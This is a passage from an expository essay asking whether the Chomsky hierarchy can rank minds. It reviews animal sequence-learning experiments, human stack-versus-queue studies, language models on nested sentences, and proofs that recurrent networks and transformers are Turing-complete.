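Experimenters avoid this conclusion by asking which finite-state rules a subject could plausibly have learned. Rogers and Hauser accept that nobody can rule out a finite list, but they think a subject is unlikely to have one that includes strings longer than any it has heard. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about learning rather than on the hierarchy. It is also weaker for animals than for people, because the experiments rarely go beyond four of each sound, and four is about as high as many vertebrates can count.

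### Baboons and mirrored sequences

Counting is an easy way to solve $A^nB^n$, so some researchers have turned to grammars in which particular items must match. In a mirror grammar, the second half of a string reverses the first, as in ABC–CBA. This grammar is context-free because a stack can handle the reversal. In a repeat grammar, which is context-sensitive, the second half copies the first, as in ABC–ABC.

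Malassis, Dehaene and Fagot (2020), in *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar*, tested fourteen Guinea baboons. A blue dot moved through two or three places on a touchscreen with sixteen possible locations. A red dot then appeared in the same places, in either mirrored order (the context-free grammar) or repeated order (the context-sensitive one), and the baboon had to touch it each time it moved. The baboons only had to follow the dot, so they could do the task without learning any grammar. If they learned the pattern, they should be slower when the dot broke it.

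After 3,840 trials on sequences with two places in each half, the baboons saw sequences with three, some with the last two positions swapped. Over all three rounds of tests, they took an average of 439 milliseconds to touch the first misplaced dot in a mirror sequence, compared with 420 when the dot in that position was correct. The difference was not significant in the first round, but it was in the next two, which followed another 1,920 practice trials. In one of those two rounds, no sequence contained a fragment from training. The baboons did not slow down for violations of the repeat grammar, averaging 426 milliseconds for a misplaced dot and 435 for a correct one.

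Eight university students did the same task after only 128 practice trials for each grammar. They slowed down by 157 milliseconds for mirror violations and 106 for repeat violations, and all of them could state the rules afterwards.

Malassis and colleagues are cautious about the apparent division by formal class, which puts baboons at the context-free level and people above it. They note that retrieving items in their original order does not seem harder in practice than reversing them, and that birds and rats can repeat a fixed sequence forwards. The formal order of the two grammars may therefore not match how difficult they are for a brain.

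The baboons' response times suggest another reason for the difference. They touched each red dot in a mirror sequence more slowly than the one before, as if the most recently shown location were the freshest in memory. The students showed no such trend. This kind of memory would help an animal in the mirror task, because the next location it needs is always the freshest one remaining, whereas in the repeat task it has to touch the freshest location last.

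Malassis and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this explanation. When they mixed mirror and repeat sequences in equal numbers, so that neither pattern reliably predicted the next location, the baboons no longer slowed down for mirror violations. The baboons had therefore learned something from the training, but they could have learned to expect the location freshest in memory that had not yet come up again. For three locations, memories that fade with time give the same order as a stack, so the experiment does not distinguish the two.

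Malassis and colleagues report that, in earlier work, Jiang and collaborators taught two macaques to produce mirror sequences themselves. The monkeys then succeeded with new arrangements on the screen and with sequences longer than those in their training. Their success with longer sequences is probably the best evidence against the strongest form of Fitch's hypothesis. They needed tens of thousands of trials, while preschool children needed about five. The monkeys also learned to produce a set of repeat sequences, but the researchers did not test whether they could produce new ones.

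### Two crows and their brackets

In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022) had two carrion crows produce sequences instead of judging them. The crows saw brackets scattered over a touchscreen and had to peck them in a set order. They learned { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The researchers then showed them the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], together for the first time. They rewarded any order as long as the crows pecked all four brackets, so the order the crows chose would show what they had learned from the training.

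In 80 of 212 such trials (38%), the crows nested one pair inside the other, as in ( [ ] ). Random pecking would do this about 8% of the time. The crows produced crossed sequences such as ( [ ) ] in 38 trials and placed the pairs side by side in 17. The remaining 77 fitted none of these types. Liao and colleagues compare the crows' rate of nesting with that of three- and four-year-old children on the same task, and note that macaques did worse until they had more training.

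Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot replied in 2023 that ordinary associative learning could produce this result. Lind and Jon-And (2025) endorse and explain their account in *Sequences and animal intelligence*. The closing brackets had a border around them, and in training a crow never earned a reward by starting with a bordered symbol. So it begins with the unbordered ones, say ( and then [. It has also learned that ] comes straight after [, so it pecks ] next. It has learned not to peck the same symbol twice, which leaves only ). The crow therefore produces ( [ ] ) without needing to remember which bracket it opened first.

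Liao and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, because critics had raised it against the macaque results. They agreed that two pairs of brackets could not settle the matter. In their second experiment, the crows nested the pairs in 184 of 253 trials. But each bracket could keep the position in the sequence it had held in training, so the crows could have nested the pairs by remembering positions.

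Liao and colleagues' main answer was a third experiment with three pairs of brackets. The crows learned two lists of six brackets, then saw new combinations of pairs from both. They produced fully nested sequences in 579 of 1,343 trials (43%), when chance would give less than 1%. In "swap" lists, a pair from one training list replaced the pair in the same position in the other, and the crows nested 65% of these. The remaining "joint" lists put two pairs from the same position together, for instance both outer pairs with one middle pair. The crows nested 31% of these, which Liao and colleagues regard as compelling evidence of recursion because the remembered positions conflict. A list with two outer pairs and a middle pair also has no opening bracket that was directly followed by its partner in training.

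The joint lists are less decisive than they seem, because memory for position alone could explain how often the crows nested them. Suppose a crow remembered only where in a sequence each bracket belonged. Given two outer pairs and a middle pair, it would peck the two outer opening brackets in either order, then the middle pair, then the two outer closing brackets in either order. Half of its sequences would be properly nested by chance. The same is true of every joint list, since each has exactly two pairs from the same position. On a swap list, no two brackets share a position, so the crow would get the whole sequence right. Ignoring slips, memory for position therefore predicts that crows will nest joint lists about half as often as swap lists, which is close to the observed rates of 31% and 65%.

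Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on position fails to explain their data. If the crows had relied on position, their wrong guesses would have produced partly crossed sequences. Few responses counted as crossed, but more than half fell outside the three main types, and these could include partly crossed sequences. Lind and Jon-And say only that the third experiment probably has the same explanation as the first, and do not work through the joint lists.

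A stronger test would be to train crows on two pairs and see whether they can nest three. Liao and colleagues considered this but decided against it because even children struggle to extend nesting deeper without help. They present their two birds only as proof that some crows have the ability.

### Memory that fades

Rey and Fagot's explanation concerns sequences that an animal performs. For sequences that it hears or sees, Lind and Jon-And defend the trace-memory model, in which each stimulus leaves a trace that weakens within seconds or minutes. The animal stores only a collection of traces, some fresher than others, and not the order of events. It responds to a new sequence according to how closely the resulting collection resembles one it has learned about.

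A toy example shows what such a memory can distinguish. Suppose each sound leaves a trace of strength 1, which halves with every further sound, and traces of the same kind add up. After AABB, the strengths are 0.375 for A and 1.5 for B. After ABAB, they are 0.625 and 1.25, which is different enough for an animal to tell the two strings apart. But AAABBB leaves about 0.22 and 1.75, while AABBB leaves about 0.19 and 1.75. An animal with this memory could learn the starlings' first task but would have great trouble telling strings with equal numbers of As and Bs from strings with unequal numbers.

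Lind and Jon-And apply the model to a second zebra finch study by van Heijningen's group, published in 2013. The birds learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. A person might describe the rule as "begins and ends with the same sound". When the researchers then played longer strings, the finches mostly ignored ABBA and BAAB, which obey that rule, and responded to ABAB and BABA, which break it. The last three sounds of each string account for this. ABBA ends in BBA, which the birds had learned to ignore, and ABAB ends in BAB, which they had learned to respond to.

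The original researchers recognised that a rule against repeated sounds would explain those choices equally well, so they retrained the birds on strings that no such rule could sort. Performance fell sharply, and only two birds reached the required standard, apparently by memorising individual strings. The trace model had predicted this difficulty, because some strings the birds had to accept, such as ABBA, leave almost the same traces as strings they had to reject, such as BBA.

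In a 2017 analysis of more than a hundred experiments, Stefano Ghirlanda, Lind and Magnus Enquist found that the model fitted how animals remember sequences. Budgerigars may be an exception. Some researchers think they can extend a rule to unfamiliar sounds, but Lind and Jon-And reply that the relevant data come from a stage when the birds were still being rewarded for correct answers, so they could have been learning the new strings one by one. The starlings' rejection of unequal numbers also seems hard to reconcile with the model, unless the birds had learned finer differences in training than the toy example allows.

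If the model is right, people differ from other animals in a way that the hierarchy does not capture. Lind and Jon-And think humans are unusual in remembering order faithfully. An animal that distinguishes ten stimuli has to learn what to do in ten situations if it attends only to the latest stimulus, but in a thousand if it attends to the exact order of the last three. They suggest that for most species the benefit would be too small to justify the extra learning, so evolution would not favor it. A finite-state automaton can easily store the exact order of three sounds, so the boundary between humans and other animals would lie inside the regular class, far below the one that Fitch and Hauser set out to test.

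### Finer distinctions below the regular level

Rogers and Hauser had already concluded that the tamarin experiment used too coarse a scale. Its easy pattern, $(AB)^n$, belongs to the lowest class of regular languages, and its hard pattern lies above all the regular languages, so the monkeys' limit could fall anywhere in the wide range between them. *On the pursuit of the brain network for proto-syntactic learning* similarly argues that linguists had paid so little attention to the lower grammars that researchers concentrated on whether an animal could reach the context-free level.

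As a remedy, Rogers and Hauser propose testing animals on the classes within the regular languages, which Voudouris and colleagues later used for neural networks. Each class corresponds to a kind of information that a subject must register, whatever mechanism it uses. The table gives a pattern for each class and a pair of strings that an experimenter could use to test for it.

| Class | Example of a pattern | Fits | Does not fit | What the subject must register |
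|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | A and B alternate | ABABAB | ABBBAB | The last few sounds |
| Locally testable | At least one B | AABAA | AAAAA | Which short sequences have occurred so far |
| Threshold testable | Exactly one B | ABAAAA | ABAABA | How often they have occurred, up to a limit |
| Threshold testable with order | A B comes before any C | ABACA | ACABA | The order in which they occurred |
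| Monadic second-order (all regular languages) | An even number of Bs | BBBB | BBBBB | Any fixed amount of information |
| Context-free | $A^nB^n$ | AAABBB | AAAABB | An amount that grows with the string |

Rules in the first class, called strictly local, can only list permitted short sequences. For alternation, strings must start with A, end with B, and otherwise contain only the pairs AB and BA. No such list can express "at least one B". It would have to permit long runs of As at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, because a string with a single B may have As on either side. But then it would also permit a string made entirely of As. To reject that string, a subject has to remember whether a B has occurred, however long ago, which requires a rule of the next class.

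Similar arguments separate the other classes. For example, AAABAAA and AAABAAABAAA contain the same sequences of up to three sounds, so a subject that remembers only which of these sequences have occurred cannot tell one B from two. Longer runs of As create the same problem for subjects that remember sequences of any fixed length.

Placing an animal on this finer scale would be more informative than calling the patterns it learns "regular", but the scale would still not measure how difficult a pattern is for people. Rogers and Hauser construct an English sentence in which people were left by people who were left by people, and so on, and require an even number of "by" phrases. The pattern is regular, but most English speakers would not notice it without deliberately looking for it. The same speakers handle, with no conscious effort, many sentences that are beyond any finite-state grammar.

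Two recent studies of great apes show how hard it is to use even the lower part of the scale. In *Non-adjacent dependency processing (or lack thereof) in bonobos*, Leroux, Lahiff and colleagues (2025) played computer-generated tones to seven captive bonobos, including Kanzi, who was famous for his language training. In one condition, tone A was always followed directly by B, and C by D. In the other, an unrelated tone separated each pair, as in AXB. Both patterns are strictly local, because they can be checked by looking at only two or three consecutive tones at a time.

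After at least ten sessions of 240 sequences each, the researchers tested whether the bonobos looked sooner or longer at the loudspeaker when a pattern was broken, for example when A was followed by D. They found no sign of this for either pattern. Chimpanzees and marmosets had passed the same kind of test in an earlier study. Nobody believes that bonobos belong below marmosets at the very bottom of the hierarchy, which is where these results would put them if read as a ranking. Because the bonobos seldom turned round in the first condition, Leroux and colleagues moved the loudspeaker closer to their line of sight for the next one, in case the animals lacked motivation. An animal that fails to react may be unable to detect the pattern, or it may have little interest in tones.

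De Gregorio, Gamba and Lameira (2025), in *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, studied natural calls instead of artificial strings. In Sumatra, an experimenter crawled over the forest floor under a sheet with a tiger print or another pattern, and the team recorded the alarm calls of seven wild females. The researchers sorted the calls into three levels by the silences between them. Calls no more than 0.2 seconds apart formed a combination, combinations up to 2 seconds apart formed a bout, and bouts up to 20 seconds apart formed a series. They found a regular beat at each level, although within combinations it was statistically clear only for the tiger print. They interpret this rhythm inside a rhythm inside a rhythm as recursion, and as a sign that recursion evolved gradually.

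The orangutan calls do not need a supra-regular grammar. A finite-state automaton can produce three levels of regular beat with nested loops, because the depth is fixed and nothing late in the series has to match anything early in it. The nesting may still matter for the evolution of language, but it does not show that orangutans have the stack-like memory that Fitch's hypothesis is about.

### What a formal class can show

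The orangutan study raises the question of when a higher grammar is justified in classifying natural behaviour. Morita and Koda (2019), in *Superregular grammars do not provide additional explanatory power*, fitted both regular and context-free grammars to recorded sequences of gibbon song. The context-free grammars predicted the songs no better, but they needed fewer rules. A similar analysis of human language had given a similar result, so Morita and Koda concluded that nobody could yet reject the idea that the same type of grammar governs gibbon song and human language.

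De Santo and Rawski (2020), in *What can formal language theory do for animal cognition studies?*, reject this reasoning. The classes are nested, so every regular language also has a context-free grammar, and finding one for gibbon song reveals nothing about gibbons. A class is informative only if it is the lowest one that can describe the song. No known animal song appears to require more than a regular grammar, even if we assume it could continue without limit, as linguists do with sentences.

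They also deny that having fewer rules is an advantage in itself. A context-free grammar can be exponentially smaller than a finite-state description of the same language, but a machine that uses it needs extra memory, such as a stack. Whether the smaller grammar is better overall depends on how hard it is for the animal to supply that memory, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. Assuming from the start that the shorter grammar is more likely would therefore be circular.

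Like Morgan, De Santo and Rawski prefer the lower process even when a higher one gives the simpler account. This position is harder to maintain when the evidence is a finite sample. Two grammar rules generate $A^nB^n$ for every n: write AB, or put an A before and a B after any string already made. A finite automaton that accepts these strings only up to n = 1000 needs about two thousand states. If a subject handled every string up to that limit, most people would credit it with the two-rule grammar, largely because that grammar is shorter.

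De Santo and Rawski think the hierarchy is most useful in experiments on learning. An animal that hears a few examples has to generalise from them, and researchers can tell what sort of pattern it has inferred from the strings it then accepts. If members of a species consistently infer patterns of a given class across many grammars, researchers may conclude that the species can recognise patterns at least that complex. No animal experiment has yet come close to that standard, since each tested only one or two supra-regular grammars.

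Benítez-Burraco and Boeckx argue that if an animal mastered a language at the level of human syntax, one could conclude only that it had learned that pattern, not how it had done so, because any pattern can be computed in several ways and the hierarchy does not distinguish them. The animal's success would also not show that it shares a component of human language, because no region of the hierarchy belongs to natural languages alone. Some of the most characteristic facts about natural languages are unrelated to the hierarchy's levels. For example, no known language has a rule that requires counting past two, although a finite-state automaton could easily follow one.

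## Whether people use the memory that the hierarchy assigns to them

The hierarchy pairs nested patterns with a stack, and many researchers have assumed that people use something like a stack to produce or understand nested sequences. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey, 2025) tested this assumption on adults, who behaved as if they were using a different kind of memory, called a queue.

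### Stacks and queues

Suppose someone has stored the list A, B, C and must produce either CBA or ABC. A stack returns the last item first, so producing CBA takes only one step per item. To produce ABC, the person first has to move all three items onto a second stack, which leaves A on top. The formal theory ranks copying a list of any length above reversing it because copying needs this second stack.

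A queue returns the first item first, like a line of customers at a counter, so ABC is now the easy order. To produce CBA, the person starts at the front each time, taking three steps to pass A and B and reach C, two to pass A and reach B, and one to reach A. Reversing four items from a queue takes ten steps, while copying them takes four.

People's response times should therefore differ between the two kinds of memory. Someone reversing a list from a stack should keep an even pace, while someone using a queue should start slowly and speed up, as people do when they repeat a list of digits backwards.

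### An experiment with coloured shapes

Ferrigno and colleagues recruited 100 adults online and assigned 50 to each of two grammars. Participants saw pairs of matching shapes, one blue and one red, scattered on the screen, and had to work out by trial and error what order to click them in. In the centre-embedded grammar, the red shapes reversed the order of the blue ones, as in blue moon, blue crown, red crown, red moon. In the cross-serial grammar, the red shapes repeated the blue order, as in blue moon, blue crown, red moon, red crown. If sequences can be any length, the first grammar is context-free and the second is context-sensitive.

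Both groups learned two training sequences of four shapes equally quickly. They then worked with new shapes in sets of four, six and eight. They received no corrections during the first five trials with each set. The table gives the percentage of fully correct sequences in those trials and the score expected from someone who knew only that blue comes before red.

| Shapes in the sequence | Centre-embedded | Cross-serial | Knowing only "blue before red" |
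|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79 | 86 | 50 |
| 6 | 44 | 76 | 17 |
| 8 | 55 | 72 | 4 |

Participants did better on the grammar from the higher class. The centre-embedded group's fall from 79% to 44% suggests that some members had learned a rule that worked only for four shapes, such as "the first and last shapes match". A finite-state automaton could follow that rule. After corrected practice with six shapes, the group did no worse on eight. On the six-shape trials, 16% of the centre-embedded group's responses were perfect cross-serial sequences, while the cross-serial group made the opposite mistake less than 1% of the time.

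For the response times, Ferrigno and colleagues used correct sequences from the later practice trials and left out the first red click, since the pause before it might reflect planning. In the centre-embedded group, each red click came about 137 milliseconds faster than the one before in six-shape sequences, and 186 milliseconds faster in eight-shape ones. The cross-serial group sped up too, but by about 100 milliseconds less per click. Since both groups had the same number of shapes left to find at each point, the extra speeding-up probably comes from having to reverse the order. (The baboons that touched a moving dot had slowed down over a mirrored sequence.)

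Ferrigno and colleagues then built two computer models, one with a stack and one with a queue, and fitted both to each participant's clicks and response times. They used what they call a Bayesian mixture model, in which a participant could make errors by following the wrong rule, forgetting or swapping stored items, or not paying attention. They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models. The queue model fitted better by 2,250 points for centre-embedded sequences, but the stack model fitted better by 791 points for cross-serial ones.

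The second result is odd, because no theory predicts that people use stacks only for the sequences least suited to stacks. Ferrigno and colleagues trace it to the pause before the first red click, which grew with the length of the list, as the stack model predicts for cross-serial sequences. But this pause also grew in the centre-embedded group, and so did the pause before the first blue click, where neither model predicts an increase. Ferrigno and colleagues suggest that people were looking over the shapes. That is plausible, but neither model included a looking stage, so the models can't test it.

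This task therefore gives good evidence that people use a queue for centre-embedded sequences, but the finding may not extend to language. Ferrigno and colleagues think their participants probably followed rules they could have put into words, whereas speakers can seldom state the grammatical rules they follow. They also cite experiments on sentence comprehension in which extra clauses between a verb and its noun made people less accurate but no slower, as if they reached the noun directly without searching through a list.

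A queue is also awkward to place on the hierarchy. A finite-state machine with an unlimited queue can do anything a Turing machine can, if it can return items to the back of the queue. But this is no reason to move the participants to the top class, because they used the queue for a small task and did it more slowly than a stack would have.

### Dutch and German verbs

In 1986, Emmon Bach, Colin Brown and William Marslen-Wilson found the same order of difficulty in natural language. In German, the sentence "Hans has seen Peter help the children swim" has the word order "Hans has Peter the children swim help seen". The last noun goes with the first verb, so the pairs are nested. The Dutch order is "Hans has Peter the children seen help swim", with the verbs in the same order as their nouns, so the pairs cross. Such crossing is the main reason linguists place natural languages slightly above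 the context-free level.

Bach and his colleagues played such sentences to speakers of each language, who rated them from 1 (easy) to 9 (difficult). They also collected ratings of paraphrases with a simpler structure that was the same in both languages, to allow for the complexity of the content. According to an online formalisation of the study, *Bach, Brown & Marslen-Wilson (1986)*, Dutch sentences with three verbs averaged 5.42, which was 1.36 points harder than their paraphrases. The German ones averaged 6.16 or 5.81, depending on the form of the last verb, and were about 2 points harder than their paraphrases. Crossing has a modest advantage, which Bader (2018), in *The Limited Role of Number of Nested Syntactic Dependencies*, puts at about 0.4 points on average. Bader also notes that both languages become hard to follow at three verbs.

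Yadav, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies*, repeated the comparison online with written sentences and again found the Dutch structure easier, although the difficulty showed up in different places. They attribute the result to distance, because in a German sentence with three verbs the auxiliary "has" is six words away from the verb it belongs to, whereas no link in the Dutch sentence spans more than four. But the links in their diagrams add up to 16 words for German and 18 for Dutch, so the explanation has to depend on the longest link, not the total. In the online formalisation, which counts only the links between nouns and verbs, the totals are equal. The explanation preferred there is that a Dutch listener hears the main verb first and can attach each later verb to it, while a German listener has to hold the pieces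 until the end.

Neither explanation refers to the class of the grammar. In formal theory, the class does affect worst-case parsing time, which grows with the cube of sentence length for a context-free grammar and with the fifth power or more for grammars that allow crossing. Yadav and colleagues mention a parser for one such grammar whose worst-case time grows with the 28th power of sentence length, but whose average time grew roughly with the cube. Even a correct ranking by worst-case time can therefore be a poor guide to the parsing time of sentences people actually hear.

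Experiments with artificial grammars give similar results. *Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity?* (Öttl, Jäger and Kaup, 2015) found no difference between nested and crossed patterns. *Processing multiple non-adjacent dependencies* (De Vries, Petersson and colleagues, 2012) found that people had trouble with the middle pair of a nested sequence but not of a crossed one. Results were much the same for native speakers of German and Dutch, so practice with their own language is unlikely to explain the difference. In a 2022 study by Silva and collaborators, people looked more often at the errors in nested strings, as they might if they were using a stack, but Ferrigno and colleagues point out that those participants had not clearly learned either grammar.

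People may still have a stack of some kind. In 1990 the linguist Aravind Joshi designed a more elaborate stack machine in which items wait longer in the German order than in the Dutch one, which fits the ratings. But the findings are a problem for the ranking. If a tester saw someone produce cross-serial sequences and placed them in the context-sensitive class, the tester would probably be wrong to infer that the context-free pattern must be easier for them.

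### Strings and structures

Linguists distinguish a grammar's *weak generative capacity*, the set of strings it produces, from its *strong generative capacity*, the set of structures it gives those strings. The phrase "old men and women" is one string with two structures, since the women may or may not be old. Similarly, two grammars could both produce the string AABB, but one could pair the first A with the last B while the other pairs it with the first B.

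Dutch verbs mostly don't mark which noun they belong to, so a context-free grammar could produce the right strings of nouns and verbs but pair them wrongly. Linguists needed evidence from Swiss German, where the verb determines the case of its noun, to show from the strings alone that a natural language can exceed the context-free level.

Ferrigno and colleagues, like most researchers who use artificial grammars, studied only weak capacity. A scale of minds needs at least strong capacity, because Morgan's canon concerns the process behind a behaviour, and two systems that accept the same strings may assign them different structures. Even strong capacity is not enough, because a person could match the red crown with the blue crown using either a stack or a queue. Chomsky did not intend the stack to describe the steps people go through, and Ferrigno and colleagues accordingly treat it as one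 hypothesis among several.

Researchers can get some evidence about how people structure a sentence by giving them a task other than accepting it. Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 study that tested 372 speakers of Chinese, English or both, and language models including ChatGPT. The people and models had to infer from one example which words to delete from a sentence. Both tended to delete whole constituents, which are groups of words that act as a unit, such as "the old dog". This suggests that both represent some of the sentence's structure, but it does not show what kind of memory they use to build it.

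### The finite-memory objection

A more radical objection is that the hierarchy may be unable to rank minds. If finite memory makes both a hydra's nerve net and a human brain finite-state automata in the strict sense, then a thermostat, a crow and a supercomputer also belong in the lowest class, and the higher classes are empty.

The usual reply is that the hierarchy describes a procedure apart from any limits on memory. The number of states in a physical system is rarely a useful description of it. A memory of 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nobody could explain how a program works by listing them. It is more informative to say that the program puts items on a stack and takes them off, and that it fails when the stack is full.

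Adding memory provides a rough test of this reply. Someone who knows the rule "click the red shapes in the reverse order of the blue ones" will lose track at thirty pairs, but with pencil and paper could go on indefinitely without learning anything new. Paper won't help someone who knows only that the first and last of four shapes match. Both people are strictly finite-state systems, but they have learned different things. In the colour experiment, three or four blue shapes were well within an adult's memory span, so Ferrigno and colleagues could attribute many of the failures at six shapes to problems with the rule rather than limited memory.

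The reply works less well when the limits are part of the procedure. If people had an ideal stack with room for only a few items, the number of unfinished pairs should determine when they fail. De Vries and colleagues had suggested that trouble begins at three nested or crossed pairs. Bader tested this with German sentences. Readers found three nested pairs only marginally acceptable when all three verbs stood together in one clause, but they accepted four pairs spread over two clauses as readily as sentences with two pairs. A simple cap on the number of stored items cannot explain that. *The language faculty that wasn't* presents a rival view that people's trouble with nesting reflects general limits on sequence learning. If that is right, an account that sets the limits aside would describe an ability that people do not have.

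### Nested sentences in people and language models

Language models can retain far more earlier words than people can, so comparing the two can help show how much of the human difficulty with nested sentences comes from memory. The first comparisons seemed to favour people. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), Yair Lakretz and colleagues gave transformers the start of a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet…" and checked whether they preferred "holds" to "hold". The models were nearly perfect without "near the cabinet" but fell below chance with it.

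Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the human participants had received instructions, feedback and 40 practice trials, while the models had received none of these. He gave Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, two short example sentences before each question. It then made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight examples its error rate stayed below 10%. When he nested the sentences more deeply, it still did better than people did on the easier ones. The human data also suggested that people were near chance when they first met the hardest sentences. Researchers who test animals know well that a subject can fail because it has not understood the task.

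To choose "holds", a model only has to find one noun and identify it as singular. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) used 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses, and models had to work out who had done what to whom, and with what consequences. Half the sentences were plausible, and the rest had the same syntax but unlikely content, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Without a chain of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 80% correct with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six.

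The gap between plausible and implausible sentences also widened with depth. On the simplest questions about sentences with six nested clauses, Claude scored 81% when the content was plausible and 43% when it was not. A system that worked only from syntax would have scored the same on both, so Claude must have relied partly on knowledge of what usually happens in the world, the kind of lower process that Morgan told psychologists to look for. With a chain of thought, the scores rose to 95% and 92%. These models are well behind current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but matched sentences of this kind would work as a test for any system.

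Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people on plausible and implausible sentences with up to four nested clauses. On the plausible ones, accuracy was 83% with one nested clause, 67% with two, 39% with three, and 72% with four. Plausible content made no difference with one nested clause, helped with two and four, and hurt with three. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to syntax when they can't use meaning as a shortcut. But each figure is based on 18 answers from three people about a single sentence, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

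In the review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (June 2026), Lappin concludes that models now exceed people on nested agreement, partly because they can retain more earlier material. People manage with less memory by filtering out much of what they hear. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) regard the models' memory for previous words as a defect if the aim is to explain human language, and call for models with more human-like memory.

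A higher score on nested sentences therefore does not put a model in a higher class than a person. The model may have more memory for the same procedure, or it may use a different one, since a transformer can consult any earlier word in its input without working through the others in stack or queue order. Test conditions also affect the comparison. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) discusses a language task on which people outscored models when they could reread the prompts. Preventing them from rereading lowered their accuracy and narrowed the gap. The paper says this may give models an unfair advantage, because they keep the whole text available while people have to rely on memory.

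## Turing completeness in transformers and in trivial systems

Test scores cannot show which class a network belongs to, so several researchers have tried to prove it mathematically. Their proofs put recurrent networks and transformers at the top of the hierarchy, level with the Turing machine. But very simple systems can also reach this level, including some that a child could operate with squared paper.

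### What the top level requires

A Turing machine consists of an endless tape and a control unit, which is a finite-state automaton with a fixed table of rules. For each state and symbol under the machine's head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine may take any number of steps. The control unit can be tiny, so nearly all of the machine's power comes from unlimited memory and time.

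A family of systems is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some member of the family carries out the same computation. A single system is *universal* if it can imitate every Turing machine, given a description of the machine as part of its input. Ordinary computers would be universal if their memory were unlimited. Some proofs about neural networks construct a new network for each computation, while others use one network for all of them.

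### A tape inside a number

A recurrent network has a fixed number of units, so Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, stored a Turing machine's endless tape in the digits of the units' values. They represented the tape as two stacks, one holding the symbols to the left of the head and the other holding those to the right. Moving the head means taking a symbol off one stack and putting it on the other.

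They wrote each stack of bits as a fraction in base 4, using the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. A stack that holds 1, 0, 1 from the top down becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 55/64. If q is the fraction and b is the bit on top or about to go there, the two stack operations are:

$$\text{push: } q \to \frac{q}{4}+\frac{b}{2}+\frac{1}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{pop: } q \to 4q-2b-1$$

Both operations need only multiplication by a constant and addition, which the network's units already do. To read the top bit, a unit computes 4q − 2, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. This gives the exact bit because the encoding never uses the digits 0 and 2, which leaves a gap between the values of stacks with a 0 on top and those with a 1 on top.

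Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal network, but the proof depends on unlimited precision. Each bit on a stack takes up two binary digits of the fraction that encodes the stack, so a 64-bit number holds at most 32 stack bits. If the units can only be on or off, the network is just a finite-state automaton.

### How a transformer reconstructs a tape

A transformer can attend to everything it has written. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*, used this ability to simulate a Turing machine without storing its tape. Their transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the state, the symbol under the head and the latest move. It reconstructs the tape's contents from these records.

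To produce the next token, it first looks up the machine's rule for the current state and symbol, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the move. Next it adds up all the moves so far, counting +1 for a move to the right and −1 for a move to the left. The total is the cell where the head now stands. Finally it finds the last time the head was at that cell and copies the symbol that the machine wrote then. Nothing can have changed the cell since, because the machine writes only where its head is. If the head has never been there, the cell is blank. (The machine begins with one pass over its input, so the record covers the input too.)

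Suppose that a machine has taken five steps, starting at cell 0 of a blank tape.

| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Score when looking back from step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | blank | A | +1 | 0.2133 |
| 2 | 1 | blank | B | +1 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 2 | blank | A | −1 | −0.0652 |
| 4 | 1 | B | C | −1 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0 | A | A | +1 | 0.0405 |

The moves add up to 1, so at step 6 the head is at cell 1. It was also there at steps 2 and 4. The symbol written at step 4 replaced the one from step 2, so the machine now reads C.

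The transformer finds step 4 by attention, the mechanism that lets each position draw on information from others. Pérez and colleagues used *hard attention*, which picks out the best match and ignores everything else (or averages the best matches if there is a tie). In their construction, the best match is the past step whose score is closest to zero. If the machine has taken n steps and its head is now at cell c, the score of step k, when the head was at cell $c_k$, is:

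$$\frac{c-c_k}{nk}+\frac{1}{3n^2k^2}$$

The first term is zero for every step at the right cell. The second term is smaller for later steps, so it selects the most recent visit.

These scores shrink quickly. After a million steps, the score of a correct match can be as small as $3 \times 10^{-25}$, and the network must still distinguish it from its neighbours. Longer runs therefore need more digits of precision, although the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Pérez and colleagues also proved that their transformers are not Turing-complete at fixed precision.

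### One network for every program

Pérez and his colleagues needed a new transformer for each Turing machine. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a single transformer that can run any program in its prompt. The prompt uses a machine code of 23 tokens, with instructions such as "move left on tape A" or "write 1 on tape B". The transformer writes down each instruction as it executes it and reconstructs the tapes from this record. It cannot have memorised the answers, because there are infinitely many computable functions and the transformer is finite.

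Both proofs use hard attention, whereas real language models use *softmax* attention, which gives every earlier token at least a little weight. This makes it difficult to single out one past step. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoided the problem by simulating a different machine, the *counter machine*, which has a finite control unit and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute whatever Turing machines can.

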